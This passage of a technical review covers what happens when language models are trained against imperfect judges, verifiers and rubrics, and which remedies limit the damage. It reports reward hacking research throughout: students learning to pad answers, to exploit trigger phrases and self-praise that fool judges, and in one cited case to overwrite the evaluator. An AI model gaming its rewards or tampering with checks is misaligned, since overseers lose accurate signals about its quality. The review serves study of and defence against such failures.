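The student could write several letters and a preference judge could pick the best, which a vote can't do. The teacher would then score the other letters with that letter in its prompt. The closest evidence comes from experiments that chose or produced the teacher's reference in other ways.

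A model's own correct response can be a better reference for the teacher than the dataset's solution. In *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026), the trained student scored 27.5 when the teacher saw one of the student's correct responses, 20.8 when it saw the dataset's solution, and 19.0 when it saw only the final answer. Removing the final answer from the student's response lowered the score only to 25.8, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning. However, these responses had passed a check for correctness, and a judge's choice of letter would have no such guarantee.

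The ResearchQA experiment is closer to the case of a letter, because its questions have many good answers. Using the best of six GPT-5.1 responses as the reference raised the student's score by up to 6.8 points, but GPT-5.1 is a much stronger model than the student. Rezaei and colleagues had the untrained student write the reference with the rubric in view, then showed the teacher that response instead of the rubric. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 34.0% on medical prompts, compared with 36.8% when the teacher saw the rubric. A single response may leave out some of the criteria, and it also has a particular style and structure.

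Using a judge to pick the reference would also reinforce the judge's mistakes. If eight letters are equally good, the one the judge overrates most becomes the reference, and the teacher then favours its features in the other seven. When the letters come from the student, the winner is also more likely to use a common approach, so variety could fall, as it did with SDPO's demonstrations.

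## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge, and what limits the damage?

Every judge accepts some bad responses and rejects some good ones. How much these errors harm the student depends less on how often they happen than on whether the student can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its chance depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else, such as the response's length or a stock phrase. A student can learn to cause systematic errors, for example by writing the stock phrase, but it can't learn to cause random ones. The distinction comes from controlled experiments by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

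### Random errors

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 14.5% of wrong ones, at random. If a is the student's accuracy, its average reward is

E[reward] = 0.145 + (0.90 − 0.145) · a = 0.145 + 0.755a

The reward still rises with accuracy, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant 0.145 drops out. The factor 0.755 is Youden's index, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If the index is positive, training pushes the student toward correct answers on average. If it is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

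Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error a student can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a probability p that they reversed every test result for all of its rollouts. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, or 60% of it at p = 0.2.

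On 90 other problems, the student scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with clean rewards. Compared with clean rewards, error rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, 25% lowered it by 1.4 points, and 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. The score fell substantially at 40%. These results don't fully support the title, because the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

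Reversing a whole group's results is also an unusually mild error. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual rollouts with 10% probability, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards and 0.891 for whole-group reversals at the same rate. One possible reason is that when all eight attempts at a problem fail, reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so GRPO still gets no learning signal. Wrongly accepting just one of the eight instead gives that failed attempt an advantage of +2.65.

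Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it scored after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

Real judges make systematic errors rather than random ones, and Plesner and colleagues' results show how the effects differ. In two further runs, a language model acted as the judge by predicting which tests the student's program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one also accepted more failing results.

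### Errors the student can learn

The same average error rate can produce a very different outcome. Suppose half of the student's responses are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 45% contain ordinary errors, and the judge accepts 5% of those. The remaining 5% are wrong but padded with impressive material, and the judge accepts all of them. The judge still accepts 14.5% of wrong answers overall, as before.

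In a simple model of training, each step multiplies each kind's share by e raised to the power of that kind's acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

| Step | Correct | Ordinary errors | Padded errors | Accepted by the judge | Correct, if the same errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 52% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 1% | 14% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 79% | 0% | 21% | 92% | 100% |
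| 20 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 94% | 100% |
| 30 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| 40 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 98% | 100% |

For the first few steps, training mostly replaces ordinary errors with correct answers, and accuracy peaks at about 85% around step 5. Padded errors then gradually replace correct answers because the judge accepts padded errors slightly more often. They outnumber correct answers after about 23 steps. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

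Egashira and colleagues produced this pattern with real models on simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean checker and 0.6% with one that also accepted any response containing the word "python". When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The student did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the student used it at the start of training. They conclude that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index predicts the outcome. In the example above, both measures are the same for the random and the systematic judge.

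An error can spread even when the judge doesn't prefer it to correct answers. If the judge in the example accepted every correct answer, the ratio of correct answers to padded errors would stay at ten to one. But a language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so an update that favours one kind can also favour another. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for accepted errors to gain ground:

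(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here G, H and N stand for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected errors. Each s is the weight change that most increases the log-probability of the corresponding kind of response, and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The first term is positive if moving from rejected errors towards correct answers also moves the student towards accepted errors. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In a simulation, accuracy improved when q started at 0.1, improved and then declined at 0.3, and declined throughout at 0.5.

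### The rise and fall of reward models

Researchers first measured this pattern carefully with reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements required, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized a language model against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which they called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they fitted it with

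R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL(p_S ‖ p_0)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the student and the original model, p_0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data. R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its derivative is zero, and returns to zero once d is e times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a divergence (d²) of about 7.4 and is back to its starting value at about 55.

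Choosing the best of many responses, without any training, also led to overoptimization. The formula described the effect of more preference data less well, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it. The gold model was itself only a model, so these experiments measured disagreement between two judges.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula also fits DPO-style training, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

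### Training with an exact verifier alongside

When the gold score is only a proxy for the truth, it is hard to tell whether a fall in it is real. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true score. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the student must say which features explain a decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision.

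The true score is high only if the student names the features that matter and leaves out the others. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with the exact verifier and with seven kinds of degraded verifier, while the exact verifier scored every response in the background. The true scores in the table come from policies the student had not trained on. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two separate runs.

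| What the training verifier did | Its own score at the end | True score |
|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | *0.73* |
| Scored exactly | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Used a policy with one rule missing | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Used a language model to list the cited features | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Confused some related features | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misread each feature with probability 5% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
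| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rewarded relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Misread each feature with probability 15% | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checked only that the features guaranteed the decision | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Misread each feature with probability 30% | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The verifier's score is almost useless for predicting a student's true score. Students with perfect or nearly perfect verifier scores had true scores from 0.64 to 0.87, and the outdated policy gave low scores to some of the best students.

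Training against the two verifiers that ignored extra features led the student to pad its explanations. In one late response, it cited eight features when three decided the case. With the verifier that checked only the decision, the student learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, because it already got nearly every decision right and all the rewards in a group were therefore equal. The outdated policy did no measurable harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

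Despite the title, random misreading did about as much damage as padding. But this was a lot of noise, because an error rate of 15% per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues compare verifiers by selection error, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. At the same selection error, verifiers that overrated responses did about 2.3 times as much harm as those that underrated them.

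They recommend measuring selection error on a set of test explanations before any training run. In a second implementation, the verifier that checked only for a guarantee did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original. None of their proposed explanations accounts for the gap. The good result for the language model judge comes from one run, and the judge only had to find which features a text mentioned, which is much easier than rating a letter.

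### Tests that accept wrong programs

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) reports a case where systematic errors did little harm. The MBPP programming problems come with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass them every time. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained two sets of models with GRPO on the same 250 problems, changing only which tests determined the reward, and preregistered the main analyses.

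The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than one trained with the extended tests. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 that Zhang had set as acceptable. Results were similar for two other small models.

Only part of the measured inflation came from wrong programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extended tests rejected and found that only 48% were wrong. The untrained model was already writing such programs, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps.

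A likely reason is that each mistake worked on only one problem. A program that mishandles an edge case may pass three weak tests, but the same mistake gets no reward on the next problem. Padding works on many prompts, so the student gets far more practice at it. A student that is more capable or trained for longer might still find a general trick, and Zhang doesn't rule this out.

### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

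Training against a rubric judge is closer to the situation for letters and medical advice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the trained model's responses. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three outside judges rejected.

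| Training judge | Medical prompts | Scientific prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent late progress was therefore false. The student's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the score was 0.316 and still rising when training ended.

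The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion, such as by giving one of two required warnings. In 35%, it only implied the required point, and in 29% it made a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three outside judges to compare the medical student model trained with gpt-oss-120b against the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained student gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

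The rubrics encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, and only 9% to falsehoods and other things it should avoid. A rubric can easily list five symptoms a response should mention, but not every false statement it might make. The link between this imbalance and the decline is only a correlation, and no human raters compared the responses.

Some judges reward features unrelated to the task. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the entire "answer" was a single symbol or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. When researchers trained a student against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

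Judges can also reward less obvious features of a response. When researchers trained a student against a process reward model and then rephrased its responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so wording accounted for much of the gain. Mahmoud and colleagues mention a study in which students misled a rubric judge by adding long, favourable assessments of their own answers. A confident tone may also mislead judges, but these experiments don't separate its effect from those of length and self-praise.

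*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such biases one at a time by adding a known bias to a judge before training. The researchers can then see when the student begins to exploit it and compare how easily the student discovers different biases. An artificial bias may be easier to find than the overlapping biases of an ordinary judge.

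### Matching the remedy to the error

No remedy covers all these failures.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing accepted responses | Errors that the judge accepts consistently | Reliable labels throughout training | Errors outside the sample, and disputed quality |
| A strict execution check | Work that looks good but doesn't run | A safe way to run every response | Anything bad that still runs |
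| Several judges | Errors specific to one judge | More judge calls | Errors that the judges share |
| Refreshing the judge | Errors that appear as the student changes | New labels and repeated training | Errors that the new labels repeat |
| Limiting drift from the original model | Rare errors that grow slowly | Less useful learning | Errors that are common from the start |

### Auditing a sample

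Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot detect bad outputs that the judge accepted from the training record alone. If a judge accepts 100 letters, the record is the same whether all 100 are good or 30 are bad, because the student receives the same rewards. More data from the same judge doesn't help. Any method that uses only this record to reduce the bad letters could reduce the good ones instead.

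An audit adds the missing information by finding out whether some of the accepted responses are really correct. Moya and colleagues use these labels to change the direction of each training step:

u = −λ · P · ∇p_A

Here p_A is the probability of the errors found by the audit, and its gradient, ∇p_A, is the direction that makes them more probable. The minus sign reverses that direction, and λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes any part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the correction makes accepted errors less probable without changing that rate, correct answers must become more probable.

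They tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, accuracy was 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

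The recovery is impressive, but the accepted errors in this task were all similar, so a few examples could represent the rest. A judge of letters may have dozens of weaknesses. A quarter is also a lot to check, since it could mean 20,000 expert checks in a single pass over 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts each. The theory assumes that the labels are right and that the judge never rejects a correct response.

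A smaller audit before training can at least identify the risky problems. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the extended ones. The count predicted the problems on which training would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but it didn't predict harm because training caused hardly any.

### Strict checks as filters

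Where a response can be run, a program can replace the judge. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write complete video games from a one-paragraph brief. The benchmark's own judge, a language model that looks at the running game, was easy to mislead. Replacing plain coloured blocks with artwork raised the game's art score by a factor of 1.8, although its code had not changed.

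The researchers kept only games that a game engine could launch without errors, added them to the training set and repeated the process. Over three rounds, the share of games that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%, measured on kinds of games absent from training. When they replaced the strict check with one that accepted almost any project that opened, 81% of the added games were broken, and a round of training on the games it accepted left the rate at 8.6%.

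Their second experiment, on programming problems, measured the harm from wrong acceptances more exactly. A 4-billion-parameter student gained 7.39 percentage points when all the added programs were correct, 3.59 when half were correct and 1.89 when a quarter were. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs barely reduced the gain, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. A filter for imitation can therefore be very strict. Strictness does more harm in GRPO, which trains the student away from correct responses that the verifier rejects.

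A launch check doesn't measure whether a game is any good. According to a judge that played no part in training, the number of games that both launched and followed the brief nearly tripled, from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 attempts, while the number that launched rose almost fivefold. If the two counts are comparable, the share of launching games that followed the brief fell from more than half to about a third, so the student improved more at passing the launch filter than at the task.

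A student that has access to the checking program may change it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a small model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts while solving only 1.2% of the problems.

### Several judges

A second judge helps if it catches errors the first one misses, but requiring both to approve makes the problem worse if they miss the same errors. In the three-type example, suppose a response must pass two judges that wrongly reject correct answers independently of each other. Then 81% of correct answers pass both. If the second judge catches half of the padded errors, only 50% of those pass, and training gradually eliminates them. If it misses padded errors as the first judge does, they all still pass, so their lead over correct answers grows from 10 points to 19, and they overtake correct answers after 12 steps instead of 23.

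This is a real danger because the errors of leading judges overlap heavily. GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b also make a similar mix of errors, which suggests that a better model doesn't necessarily have different weaknesses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, simply replacing the weak judge with a stronger one cut the loss of overall quality on medical prompts from 2.26 points to 0.95, but the stronger judge cost substantially more to run.

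A developer can also vary or repair the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a different random part of the rubric at each training step. This can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training begins.

### Refreshing the judge

The original student's responses may not include the tricks that a later student uses, so a judge trained or tested only on those responses may miss them. Developers can correct this with new labels, ideally on the latest student's outputs. In the three-type example, a sample of 50 accepted responses would contain about five padded errors at the start and eight at step 5. If the developer then retrained the judge so that it accepted only 5% of padded errors, their share would fall from 14% to below 1% in another five steps.

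Most of the evidence for refreshing the judge shows that fixed judges become less reliable as training proceeds, as process reward models do during reinforcement learning. The experiments above don't measure how much a refreshed judge improves the student. The labels for the new responses also have to come from people, an exact check or a judge with different weaknesses. If the old judge labels them, it will accept the padding again, and by Moya and colleagues' argument, no amount of such data will reveal the mistake.

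### Limiting drift

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The student then maximizes E[r] − β · KL(p_S ‖ p_0), and the best it can do is

p*(y) ∝ p_0(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

In the three-type example, t steps of training multiply each type's share by exp(t · r), where r is that type's acceptance rate. The penalty therefore has the same effect as stopping after 1/β steps. With β = 1, that is one step, and 67% of answers are correct. With β = 0.2, it is five steps, and accuracy is near its peak at 85%. With β = 0.04, it is 25 steps, and accuracy falls to 45%.

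The penalty can stop training near the best point, but it can't identify that point or raise the peak. Moya and colleagues tested a penalty on large gradients instead, in a simulation with a small neural network. Accepted errors still became more common, while the audit correction reduced them. Limiting how far the model moves can also lower accuracy when there is no trick to exploit. With random errors, accuracy in the example would approach 100%, but β = 0.2 would hold it at 98%. Gupta and Joshi also report that random errors lower final accuracy under such a penalty, whereas without it they might only have slowed learning.

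Mahmoud and colleagues found a more informative stopping signal that needs no judge. They give the current student the rubric, have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and compute the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The average gap in log-probability per token estimates the forward KL between the student with the rubric and the student without it. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores. With the weak judge, the training reward did not indicate that peak. But the student with the rubric follows the rubric, so this signal would miss harm that the rubric doesn't mention.

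### A fixed target compared with a maximized reward

OPSD trains the student to match a teacher's probabilities rather than to maximize a score, which should limit some kinds of reward hacking. Suppose the student pads 5% of its responses and a frozen teacher, given a poor rubric, would pad 10%. Training pushes the student towards 10% but no further, because exceeding that rate would raise the loss. Training against a judge that scores padded responses slightly higher has no such limit, and with enough of it the student may pad nearly everything.

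The closest comparison is Rezaei and colleagues' audit of medical claims, in which the share of false claims rose about a third as much with RGSD as with GRPO. This fits the argument, but GRPO's weak judge or larger number of rollouts could explain some of the difference.

In the programming experiments from Chenyu Zhou and colleagues, the student also had a fixed target, because it imitated a fixed set of programs. Its gain shrank in proportion to the share of wrong programs but was still positive when three quarters were wrong. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single reliable trigger eliminated almost all of the student's accuracy. But this comparison probably makes imitation look safer than it is, because the wrong programs had no common trick for the student to learn.

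A target protects the student only while it stays fixed. If a developer repeatedly trains the student on those of its own responses that the judge from the three-type example accepts, each round multiplies each response type's share by its acceptance rate. One round raises accuracy from 50% to 86%, and a second raises it to 89%. After 22 rounds, padded errors are more common than correct answers. A self-distillation teacher that copies the student's weights can drift in the same way, even without a judge. A frozen teacher avoids this drift but keeps whatever mistakes it had at the start.
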